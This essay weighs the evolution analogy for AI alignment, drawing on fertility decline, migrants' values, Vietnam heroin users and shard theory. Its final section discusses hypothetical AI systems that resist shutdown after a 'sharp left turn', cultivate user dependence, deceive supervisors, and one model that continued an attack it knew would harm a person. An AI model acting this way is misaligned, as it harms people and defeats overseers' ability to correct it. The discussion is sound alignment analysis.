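Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans never had fitness as a goal, so they could not have lost it. In their view, the old drives persisted but no longer match what increases fitness, like the drives of mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt.

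### Whether fitness is a goal of evolution

Selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. The writer Kaj Sotala therefore objects to treating inclusive fitness as a target that humans could miss.

Sotala's example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Suppose that colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the light version, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, which makes 80 moths. The light version's share of all copies rises from

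(2 × 36 + 48) / 200 = 0.60

to

(2 × 36 + 36) / 160 = 0.675

The light version now has the higher fitness, but the breeder was choosing light moths, not trying to increase fitness. Selection can also reverse direction. When factories blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became harder for birds to see and grew more common. Light moths became the majority again once the pollution fell.

Much of this is uncontroversial. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Soares also accepts that evolution can't want anything. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled, in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, adds that humans are only one of evolution's products, so what it seems to select for depends on how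 much weight one gives bacteria and trees.

Wild moths have no breeder, however. Dark moths spread near the factories because they left more descendants than light ones, and light moths later spread for the same reason. *Offspring* (2003), a volume on human fertility, gives the general rule that traits become more common when, on average, they maximize the long-term production of descendants. We can therefore ask whether a drive still has the effect that made it spread, without supposing that evolution has a goal. Sotala's objection explains why human minds needn't contain a goal of maximizing fitness, but it doesn't settle whether human drives still have that effect.

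### Small families before the pill

Sotala also doubts that contraception changed as much as the argument assumes. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because children need years of care to survive. Parents in many societies have limited the size of their families by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers.

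Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala suggests that people in rich countries may have few children because modern life resembles foraging more than farming in the relevant ways. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22 per cent neither had children nor wanted them.

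Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, though, because the mother has already gone through the burdens and dangers of pregnancy. Contraception is a new kind of option because it lets people avoid these while still satisfying the desire for sex.

The dates support Sotala better. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) reports that births began to fall noticeably between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America, and at the start of the nineteenth century in France. The contraceptive pill arrived only in 1960, so it can't have started the decline. Taking away a method of birth control doesn't seem to reverse the decline for long either. *Downside of Fertility* reports that births in Romania jumped after Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly banned abortion in 1967, but the increase didn't last. This suggests that Romanians still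 wanted small families and found other ways to have them.

### Wanting children and maximizing fitness

Soares had already argued that people can care about children without maximizing fitness, in reply to those who pointed to the wish for children. A maximizer would give up anything else for fitness. Soares would refuse to have his enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with a calculation that served his fitness better, even if the offer made up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. He expects other people to feel the same reluctance. A fitness maximizer would welcome even being killed and having its atoms used to build something that spread its genes as effectively as possible.

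These examples are good evidence that people don't pursue fitness above everything else. Sotala doesn't claim that they do, so the disagreement is about how much this matters. Soares treats that as a separate and more controversial question, and argues that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would not bring about a good future.

The book's supplement has a thought experiment about how far wanting children could diverge from spreading genes. In it, a future treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, which prevents illness and leaves the personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and conclude that people care about children and families rather than about propagating their DNA.

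*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that this confuses two meanings of "gene". Selection acts on units of heredity, whatever they are made of, not on the number of copies of a molecule. If the number of molecules mattered, animals could easily raise their fitness by packing extra genomes into every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. On this view, children without DNA who passed on their parents' traits would still propagate their parents' genes in the sense that matters to selection.

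The thought experiment doesn't specify whether the new machinery would pass those traits to grandchildren. If it did, the parents' wish for children would still match what selection favors. If it didn't, their genetic line would end with children they loved, but most of them might still accept the treatment. The second version supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but it relies on a guess about how people would respond to a technology that doesn't exist.

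### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges whether evolution aligned humans by the number of copies of human genes. Cannell estimates that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one, and considers it irrelevant at the level of the species that individuals may use condoms or never want children. Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by clever dinosaurs or elephants, but we have found none.

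The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we would find none if no earlier species had become that intelligent. Population size is also not what selection favours. A critic in the discussion below Cannell's essay described a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone as it spreads. Let p be the share of the population that carries it, and suppose that the average numbers of surviving offspring per individual are

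carriers: 1.05 − 0.1p

others: 1 − 0.1p

Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then each individual leaves only 0.95 offspring on average, and the population shrinks by 5 per cent every generation. This can happen because selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even when the total falls.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The size of the human population does show that intelligence has not so far been a reproductive disaster. But it is weaker evidence of what people's drives now produce, because better food supplies and lower death rates can increase the population even while each couple chooses to have fewer children.

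Katja Grace uses an even broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). Grace concedes that people have far fewer children than they could, but argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, whether a gene, an idea or a rock. Humanity may have a good chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, although Grace also sees a large risk that it will destroy itself.

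Readers objected that this replaces the success of individuals with the survival of the group, which selection can work against, as in the example of the harmful gene. The standard is also so broad that almost any lasting outcome would meet it. A long future for humanity is a forecast, so it can't yet show that human drives match anything.

### Fewer children, fewer descendants

Low fertility could still increase fitness if it led to more descendants in later generations. Parents with two children can give each child more resources, and those children might grow up to have larger families. A couple with two children would have more grandchildren than a couple with four only if the two had, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four did.

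In 1995 Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for this pattern among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but their parents did not gain grandchildren as a result. The researchers concluded that the men's fertility did not maximize fitness.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed Swedish families over several generations. According to the Royal Society's summary, having few children improved the social and economic position of descendants for up to four generations, but reduced their total number. Parents of large families may differ from other parents in ways that also affect their descendants, so family size may not be the only cause. But the result goes against the idea that having fewer children helps people spread their genes in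 the long term.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues have an explanation that relies on old drives rather than new ones. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food. Well-nourished women conceived more readily, so a good supply of food led to more children through the body's own chemistry. Money and land have no such direct effect on ovulation. Meanwhile, parents still try to give each child the skills that will pay off in adult life. With a fixed amount to spend,

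number of children = total parental investment / investment per child

If the cost of preparing a child for adult life rises from a quarter of the parents' total resources to half, the number of children falls from four to two. In an economy that rewards long education, there is no obvious limit to how much parents can usefully invest in each child. People also spend longer on their own education and on finding a partner, and fertility declines with age, so many end up with fewer children than they wanted.

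Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for this theory in American data. They don't consider their study a definitive test, partly because they ran some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses. The theory also has rivals. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations, only one of which centers on modern contraception separating sex from reproduction.

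Contraception may have a clearer effect on the link between status and fertility. In most social species, high-ranking males have more offspring, but in the richest human societies men's status and fertility are unrelated, according to Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*. Among the men Pérusse studied, status did correlate with potential fertility, estimated from how often they had sex. Without contraception and monogamy, the high-status men would probably have had more children. Their pursuit of status and sex still resembled what biologists see in other societies, but it no longer led to more offspring.

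### The verdict depends on the measure

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. China, Italy, South Korea and Spain were below 1.4. The UN still expected the world's population to grow until the 2080s, because high fertility in the past has left so many people of childbearing age.

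A simple example shows how these figures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that women in a country have an average of 1.5 children, that there are as many men as women, and that every child survives. Each child gets half of each parent's genes, so a person's expected contribution to the next generation is 1.5 × ½ = 0.75 of a full set of genes. If the descendants reproduce at the same rate, the contribution after n generations is 0.75ⁿ. After four generations it is

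0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

The person then has about five great-great-grandchildren, each with an average of one sixteenth of the person's genes.

If every lineage in the country averages 1.5 children per woman, however, this lineage's share of the population stays the same, because all the others shrink at the same rate. Suppose that a tenth of the population has three children per woman while the rest still have 1.5, that the two groups don't intermarry, and that children have families the same size as their parents did. After four generations, the group with small families has fallen from 90 to 36 per cent of the population. The country has about a fifth fewer people than at the start, but its population is growing again.

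Several readers of Cannell's essay expected selection to restore higher fertility in this way. But children often don't copy their parents, and those raised in large religious families may later leave the religion that led their parents to have many children. The recovery could take much longer or not happen at all.

Over a longer span the picture changes again. Suppose there were 5 million people before farming and there are 8.2 billion now.

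| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person's genetic contribution | After four generations at 1.5 children per woman | Falls to 32% |
| That person's share of the gene pool | The same, if everyone has 1.5 children on average | No change |
| Share held by the small-family group | After four generations beside a group with three children per woman | Falls from 90% to 36% |
| Number of humans | From before farming until now | Rises about 1,600-fold |
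| Number of humans | From before farming until four generations from now, at 1.5 children worldwide | Rises about 500-fold |

At 1.5 children per woman worldwide, the population would still be about 2.6 billion after four generations, and it would take about 26 generations, or nearly 800 years, to get back to 5 million. Cannell can therefore correctly point to an enormous increase while Yudkowsky and Soares correctly point to a steady loss. Selection depends more on each group's share of the population than on the total, and people with small families are a shrinking share.

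### What survives of the argument

Sotala later distinguished a weak form of the argument, which he accepts, from a strong form, which he rejects. In the weak form, drives that reliably had one effect in an old environment may have a different effect in a new one, and nobody knows in advance how different. The strong form treats human history as evidence that the effect will change drastically by default.

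One critic replied that the weak form is worrying enough, because abstract drives can lead to completely new behaviour. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease, but curiosity, compassion and fear of death led people to wipe out smallpox within a few generations of learning how diseases spread. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes.

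This exchange supports the claim that the drives persisted even though behaviour changed greatly. People still want sex, status and children, and contraception and longer schooling explain much of the fall in births without any change in those desires. Nobody can test the desires of people who lived 50,000 years ago, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from living foragers and old stories. Humans probably never had a goal of maximizing fitness that they could have abandoned.

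Human drives differ in how much they still promote reproduction. Sexual desire leads to conception much less often among people who use reliable contraception, and pursuing status no longer leads men in rich countries to have more children. Parental care still keeps children alive, but parents who invest heavily in a few children tend to have fewer descendants. The evidence from New Mexico and Sweden supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people's combined drives no longer produce as many descendants as they could.

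The human case doesn't support the strong form of the argument. Most people still have or want children, and the human population is still growing. In most countries with below-replacement fertility, the rate has been that low for only a few generations, which is too short a time to show whether it will recover through selection or cultural change, or stay low for centuries.

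## Human values after migration, injury and addiction

Birth rates fell over several generations, and nobody measured the same people's desires before and after. Psychologists can make that comparison when circumstances change within one lifetime, such as when someone moves to another country or takes a drug that acts on the brain's reward system. They usually ask people what matters to them, and the answers can be stable in one sense but not in another.

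### Averages, rank order and conduct

Suppose four people rate the importance of security from 1 to 6, move abroad, and rate it again. The table shows two possible results.

| | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Boris | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Galina | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ivan | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with first ratings | | +1 | −1 |

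In case A, the average rises but the rank order stays the same, with Ivan still caring most about security and Anna least. In case B, the average stays the same even though all four people changed their minds. We can't tell from either case how people behave, such as whether Anna now locks her door.

Careless or ambiguous answers also lower rank-order correlations, so the figures need some correction. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, answers from two rounds would correlate at only about 0.7 even if nobody's values had changed. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then imply a true one of about 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86.

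### From Russia to Finland

Ingrian Finns are descendants of Finns who settled near what is now St Petersburg in the seventeenth century. About 25,000 of them moved to Finland after the Soviet Union collapsed. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues questioned later migrants before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. *The mixed blessings of migration* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, 2015) gives participant numbers for the whole project, which ran from 2008 to 2013. The first round included 225 people at Finnish language courses before the move, and the later rounds included 155, 133 and 85.

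The researchers measured values with a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read descriptions of people with various aims, such as being rich, and say how much each person resembles them. Schwartz distinguishes ten values. *Value Change During the Global Financial Crisis* defines power, for example, as status and control over people and resources, and universalism as understanding and protecting the welfare of everyone and the environment. According to *Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs* (Goodwin, Polek and Bardi, 2012), the ten values lie along two dimensions. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, which includes security. The other contrasts self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, with self-transcendence, which includes universalism.

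In 2011 Lönnqvist's team reported that universalism and security had become more important to the migrants after the move, while power and achievement had become less important. The method partly links these changes, because researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's scores, so if some values go up, others have to go down. In 2013 the team reported that the migrants' values had moved back towards where they had been before migration.

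The rebound might mean that settling in a new country affects people's priorities only for a while. A newcomer without a job or a permanent home has good reason to care about security. But migrants dropping out of the study can produce the same pattern. If scores rose by 0.9 points for a third of the migrants and stayed the same for the rest, the average would rise by 0.3. If that third then left the study, the average would return to its starting point without anyone changing back. Comparing only people who answered every time avoids this problem, but those people may not be typical.

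The study also covered the years of the financial crisis, which affected values elsewhere in Europe, so the crisis may explain some of the change in the migrants' values. A comparison group of similar people who stayed in Russia would help show how much the migrants would have changed anyway.

Rudnev (2013) related migrants' values to both their country of birth and their country of residence. Such a comparison can't show on its own whether migrants' values changed. They may resemble their new neighbours because they adapted, or because they chose a country that suited them. The Ingrian Finns, whom the University of Helsinki describes as voluntary migrants, could also have chosen Finland because it suited them, but the researchers had at least measured their values before they moved.

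The values of people who don't migrate also change a little. In 2016 Taciano Milfont and colleagues reported that the values of New Zealand adults had a very stable rank order over three years, with small changes in the averages. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italians for eight years and found fairly high rank-order stability, although some averages shifted as they grew older. Changes in the migrants' averages therefore need to be compared with those that occur in ordinary ageing. The averages can also change while each person keeps much the same priorities relative to other people. None of these questionnaires can show whether the migrants behaved differently.

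### Soldiers who gave up heroin

The best-known study of behavior after a change of surroundings concerns American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. In 1971 President Nixon's drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the army test soldiers' urine for opiates before they flew home. Those who tested positive had to stay about two weeks longer for detoxification. Jaffe also asked Lee Robins, who had studied drug use among young Americans, to find out what became of the soldiers.

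Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, report that Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Interviewers reached 95 per cent of them 8 to 12 months later and got urine samples from 92 per cent. The samples and army records generally agreed with what the men said. The figures below are for the random sample.

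| | Share of all returning men |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had withdrawal symptoms for two days or more in Vietnam | about 20% |
| Used heroin at all after returning | 10% |
| Used it more than weekly for over a month after returning | 2% |
| Became addicted again | just under 1% |

If the 1 per cent of men who became addicted again had all been among the 20 per cent addicted in Vietnam, the relapse rate in that group was about 5 per cent. Points, a blog on the history of drugs and alcohol, gives the same relapse rate for the first year and 12 per cent for three years. Hall and Weier report that 5 per cent of all the men were addicted at some point in those three years, which could be up to a quarter of those addicted in Vietnam. The two summaries are hard to reconcile, but both rates are low.

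Studies of treated heroin users in the United States at the time found that more than 90 per cent relapsed within a year. Those studies counted any heroin use as relapse, while the 5 per cent figure counts only men who became addicted again, so comparing the two is misleading. Ten per cent of the men used heroin at least once after returning. If all of them had been addicted in Vietnam, they would make up about half of the addicted group. A fairer comparison is therefore more than 90 per cent against at most about 50 per cent, which is still a large difference.

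### Why so few relapsed

One explanation is that the soldiers left behind everything that reminded them of heroin. Points cites brain scans showing that places and objects associated with a drug can set off a craving for it. But the men also left behind the surroundings where they had used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates, and they went on using those drugs at similar rates at home. Losing the old cues can't be the full explanation, although home may have had its own cues for cannabis.

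Price and purity probably mattered more. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90 per cent pure and a day's supply cost $6, so most users smoked it in cigarettes. Only 9 per cent injected it. At home, a bag cost $20 and was about 10 per cent pure, which made injecting the only efficient way to use it. Most of the men said they could easily get heroin at home. Those who avoided it cited fear of addiction, illness and arrest, and the disapproval of family and friends.

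The urine test gives some further evidence that the soldiers' heroin use depended on its consequences. According to BackStory's *All Hopped Up*, soldiers who knew the test was coming stopped in time to pass it. Jaffe concluded that an immediate and certain penalty affects behaviour more than a severe but distant one. In the terms used for rats, much of their use looks goal-directed rather than habitual.

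Much of the contrast with American clinics may also come from who their patients were. Most of the soldiers used heroin less than daily and for under a year. The few who became addicted again at home had typically used opiates and other drugs before the war and injected heroin during it. Those of them who sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. People who give up heroin without help don't appear in clinic records, so the 90 per cent figure described the people who found it hardest to quit.

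Whether the soldiers' goal changed depends on how we describe it. If the goal was to get heroin, most of them lost it. But the men said they used heroin to get high, relieve boredom and homesickness, and sleep. Under-21s had limited access to alcohol in Vietnam, and heavy drinkers there were less likely to use heroin. After the men returned, heavy drinking increased as heroin use fell, especially among former heroin users, and three years later more than a third of the veterans had serious alcohol problems. The rise in drinking supports the idea that many of them still wanted the same relief and got it from alcohol. That idea would not apply to everyone, since some men who gave up heroin drank no more than before.

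### Missing senses

Studies of people who have never had a particular sense can show whether a preference needs that sense to develop, but not whether the preference would survive losing it later. The same is true of the studies of voles born without a bonding receptor.

Many studies have found that men prefer women whose waists are narrow compared with their hips. This is usually explained by what men see, either through images in the media or an inherited visual preference. *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio* (Dolan, 2010) describes a study in which Johan Karremans and colleagues asked 19 men blind from birth to feel two mannequins and rate their attractiveness out of ten. One mannequin's waist measured 70 per cent of its hips and the other's 84 per cent. Another 19 men, all sighted, looked at the mannequins, and 19 more sighted men felt them while blindfolded.

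| | Narrower waist | Wider waist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind men, by touch | about 7 | about 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Sighted men, by touch | about 7.5 | about 7 | 0.5 |
| Sighted men, by sight | about 8 | about 6.5 | 1.5 |

The preference can evidently develop without sight. Karremans and colleagues suggest that seeing may strengthen it, but the blindfolded men, who had seen women's bodies all their lives, had a slightly weaker preference than the blind men. The third group, who could see the mannequins, may have had a stronger preference because the difference was easier to see than to feel. The researchers also can't say where the blind men's preference came from. The men may have heard what other people find attractive or preferred the body that felt more typical of a woman, or the preference may be partly inborn.

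People born unable to feel pain present a similar puzzle, because one theory holds that we understand other people's pain by simulating it with our own. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) found that patients with this condition rated the pain of imagined situations much as other people did, and were about as ready to see pain in faces. The patients gave lower and more varied pain ratings to video clips of accidents in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, and the clips upset them less. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) adds that there were only 12 patients, and that the clips included a boxer badly twisting an ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar.

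The more empathetic patients rated pain higher, whereas empathy made no difference to ratings in the comparison group. In a later brain-imaging study, according to The Psychologist, the patients' empathy scores also correlated with activity in regions that help people take another person's perspective. The patients may therefore have reached normal judgements through a different process, which worked less well when they had only the accident itself to judge from. The tests measured judgements and feelings, so they don't show how readily the patients would help someone who was hurt.

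### Gambling caused by medicine

Within months, a drug can change what an adult pursues. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in learning from reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported checking 3,090 patients for binge eating and for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour. They found at least one in 17.1 per cent of patients on a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of the others. People who take the same drugs for restless legs can develop the same problems, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause.

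The drug might make rewards more attractive for as long as it is in the body, much as salt deficiency made rats want a taste they had always avoided. Or it might make the brain learn too much from each win, leaving a lasting desire to gamble. Many patients stop gambling after doctors reduce or withdraw the drug, which favours the first explanation. But by then these patients have often had other help, such as relatives taking charge of their money.

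Either way, the patients' case differs from the soldiers' because the casinos were there all along and the patients' own response to them changed. Their earlier values had been stable partly because their brain chemistry was stable.

### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that people are born with fairly crude reward circuits and learn most of their values from experience. In their account, a "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard that makes the person more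 inclined to see friends and make them happy.

On this view, a person has many values that take turns or compete, and a change of surroundings alters which are active. The soldiers fit this well, since even in Vietnam they mostly used heroin behind the lines or on leave, not in the field. The migrants' rebound fits too if settled life in Finland gradually brought back familiar situations, such as regular work. But a lasting change would have fit the theory just as easily, as the result of new shards formed in Finland. A better test would be to question the same migrants in Finland and on visits to Russia. If values depend on context, their answers should differ.

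The gambling patients are harder for shard theory to explain. If rewards build shards, months of drug-enhanced wins should leave a strong gambling shard that persists after the patients stop taking the drug. A quick recovery would suggest that much of their desire to gamble depended on their brain chemistry at the time.

Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) also uses the theory to explain why people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it is. On this account, people predict that a heroin shard would take over, so their existing shards steer them away from the drug. Similarly, someone might turn down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more selfish. Udell thinks such choices would be mysterious if people had fixed goals. But a person with one fixed goal would also avoid anything likely to replace it, so these examples count against the idea that people simply seek reward, but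 not against fixed goals. Udell admits that the theory doesn't explain well why people get better at learning from their mistakes with age, and that the theory will probably turn out to be wrong.

### The objection from behaviour genetics

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences:

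h² = V_genes / V_total

Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, reports that political values have a heritability of about 0.4, meaning that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation among people. Moral and religious values are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually makes surprisingly little difference. For some traits, heritability rises with age, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes supplied only a few simple rewards at birth and experience shaped everything else.

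Miller also rejects one of Pope and Turner's main arguments, that genes can't directly make people afraid of death because the concept of death is learned and genes can't locate it in the brain. Miller replies that genes build eyes and spines without needing access to the finished organs, and could build complex motives in the same way.

Pope and Turner accept that evolution can favour people who fear death. Their claim is about how genes produce that fear. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a desire for banknotes, which must come from simpler rewards and a lot of learning. Genes could still affect how much people want money by varying the strength of those rewards or the way the brain learns. Mathematical ability, for instance, is heritable even though nobody is born knowing algebra. One reader of Miller's essay pointed out that inborn rewards can also change with age, since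 sex drive rises at puberty without being learned.

This reply deals with the heritability figures, which can't distinguish an inborn value from one that people learn through inborn rewards. The reply also makes shard theory harder to test, because almost any heritability would be compatible with the theory. Miller's case remains stronger for motives such as sexual desire than for political opinions, because such motives appear at a predictable age in very different cultures.

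A person's values can change even if they are highly heritable. Suppose V_genes is 0.4 and V_total is 1, so heritability is 0.4. If migration then raises everyone's concern for security by one point, people differ from each other as much as before, and heritability is still 0.4. Twin studies within one country could miss such a change completely, because everyone in them has lived through much the same conditions.

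## Whether competence carries over to new situations better than goals do

The agent in CoinRun kept its skill at running and jumping when it ran past the coin. Some AI researchers think such failures follow a general rule, usually stated as "capabilities generalize further than alignment". On this view, a system in a new situation is more likely to stay competent than to do what its trainers intended. Others argue the reverse. The dispute is mostly about whether the system does what its trainers intended in new situations, rather than whether the goals it learned stay the same.

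### Errors that correct themselves

The best-known argument that competence carries over better than goals comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, and a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, at which point, in Yudkowsky's words, "reality hits back". But many different goals can fit the same training cases, and each can be perfectly consistent. If a learned goal differs from the intended one only outside training, no feedback from the world corrects the difference.

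*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire AI, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a quirk in the training data leads a model to expect the answers to logarithm problems to start with a 2. When the model later uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model traces the error and learns to ignore this expectation. In the second, raters reward flattery along with kindness, so the model comes to value making people dependent on it as well as being nice. The model might notice the goal of making people dependent, but whether it tries to get rid of that goal depends on its other goals, because no failed calculation will show that it is a mistake.

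A badly designed training environment can still teach skills. If developers accidentally train a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it learns little about the weather but a good deal about the world. Almost any hard task rewards accurate prediction and sensible planning, but feedback rewards the intended values only if it is carefully designed. Those values may even reduce the model's reward. A model that cared about people might consider whether solving ten million calculus problems was worthwhile, and score slightly worse than one that just solved them.

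This argument explains why a wrong goal may stay wrong, but not how far it will be from the right one. A model that finishes training with nearly the right goal could behave well for a long time, unless it encounters situations where the small difference matters. The next step in the argument is that a capable system will create such situations itself.

### New options and new thoughts

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations, where they learn to let certain characters remove them from the game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained in them, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". In this scenario, the company's training against wishful thinking still works because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but its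 training to accept removal fails because a system can't achieve much once it is shut down.

The system causes this shift itself, as the agent did when it became good enough at chopping trees to clear its forest. Yudkowsky's example is contraception, which humans invented. But AI developers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Steven Byrnes accepts that human evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and replaces it with a fictional story about a designer called Ev. Foresight helps a designer, but creatures that keep learning and inventing will eventually face choices that didn't exist when their designer last tested their motives.

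A system might also create a distribution shift just by thinking. The researcher Seth Herd imagines a future version of Claude that is kind and honest, has no hidden aims, and can work on long tasks and remember its conclusions. To do its work well, it often has to ask what a subgoal is for. One day it also asks why it follows the user's instructions, and finds that it doesn't know. To work out what it really wants, it considers situations far from anything in its training, such as what it would do if it ran the world. Its surroundings haven't changed, but it is now applying its values to cases on which nobody trained or tested them.

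Herd thinks the result is very hard to predict. Training on long tasks penalizes a model for switching goals halfway, but the pressure fades once the model stops switching. It may therefore be only just strong enough to prevent this during training. Reflection could also make goals more stable. An agent with several open-ended goals has a reason to rank them and to stop its future self from changing the ranking. Herd once hoped this would preserve good goals, but now thinks an agent would probably first re-examine which goals deserved protection.

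A reader objected that reasoning about a goal is not the same as changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Herd replied that hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on a goal they reached by reasoning, and some die for it. Both points seem right, and they suggest that reflection may change which goal controls behaviour even if the older drive persists. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment directly testing how reasoning about goals affects language models.

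Soares's prediction is hard to test too, though his position is consistent. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against the prediction, because understanding what people value is different from wanting it. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify the thresholds in advance. He admits that sceptics may therefore remain unconvinced until it is too late.

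### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they often use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model can be a single layer on top of a large network, which suggests that judging answers takes little extra machinery once a network represents the meaning of the text.

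People write about values constantly, so language models also have plenty of material to learn them from. Planning in a complicated world is harder to learn. Millidge argues that uncertainty is also easier to handle for values than for planning, because a cautious system can assume that an unfamiliar outcome is bad and avoid it, whereas acting effectively in an unfamiliar situation requires knowing a lot about it.

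These are good reasons to expect capable models to understand human values, but weaker reasons to expect them to act on those values. Claude Mythos 5 could say that its attack would harm a real person, yet it continued. Millidge recognizes part of this problem and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in agents that act partly on learned habits. Millidge also warns that a reward model may fail if a much more powerful system searches directly for whatever the reward model rates highly.

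Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, thinks that a well-designed agent would not search in this way. Turner compares two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about doing whatever its mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool its mother, so her judgement would have to be right about every plan the child could think of. The first child has no reason to fool its mother, because that wouldn't get any work done.

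A small calculation shows why the kind of search matters. Suppose that all the available plans are equally good, and that an agent's estimates of them have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If it picks the plan that looks best, it will overrate its choice by an average of

- 0.85 points with 3 plans
- 3.2 points with 1,000 plans
- 4.9 points with a million plans

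Someone choosing between three research projects makes a fairly small error, but an agent that searches an enormous range of plans will tend to find the ones it has misjudged most. Turner expects a reflective agent to know this and to avoid plans it is likely to misjudge, since acting on a mistaken judgment would not get it what it wants.

On this account, a value doesn't have to be perfect. A person who likes sweets will keep seeking them after losing a small part of the habit, such as salivating at the word. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably do well at school. However, the argument assumes training has given the agent roughly the right value. An agent that values making people dependent on it would protect that value from error just as carefully.

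The optimists' other main argument is that supervision doesn't have to stop when the situation changes. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so developers could learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the training data or written rules for the next. The commenter concedes that AI self-improvement, especially without human involvement, could invalidate this argument, and would like to see it banned. A respondent, who admits to being uncharitable, reduces the argument to the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

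Yudkowsky's more specific objection to relying on supervision is that people who rate AI systems make systematic errors, so a model that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. A sufficiently capable system could also deceive its supervisors. Continued feedback helps only while the people giving it can tell good behaviour from bad.

### Where the two sides part

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by looking at autonomous learning, in which a system works out for itself whether ideas make sense and fit together. A model that learns mainly from human writing picks up people's judgements along with their knowledge, so Millidge's argument applies to it fairly well. A system that makes its own discoveries can check them against each other and the world, but it may soon reach questions that people have never judged. Both claims can therefore be true, either of different systems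 or of the same system at different times.

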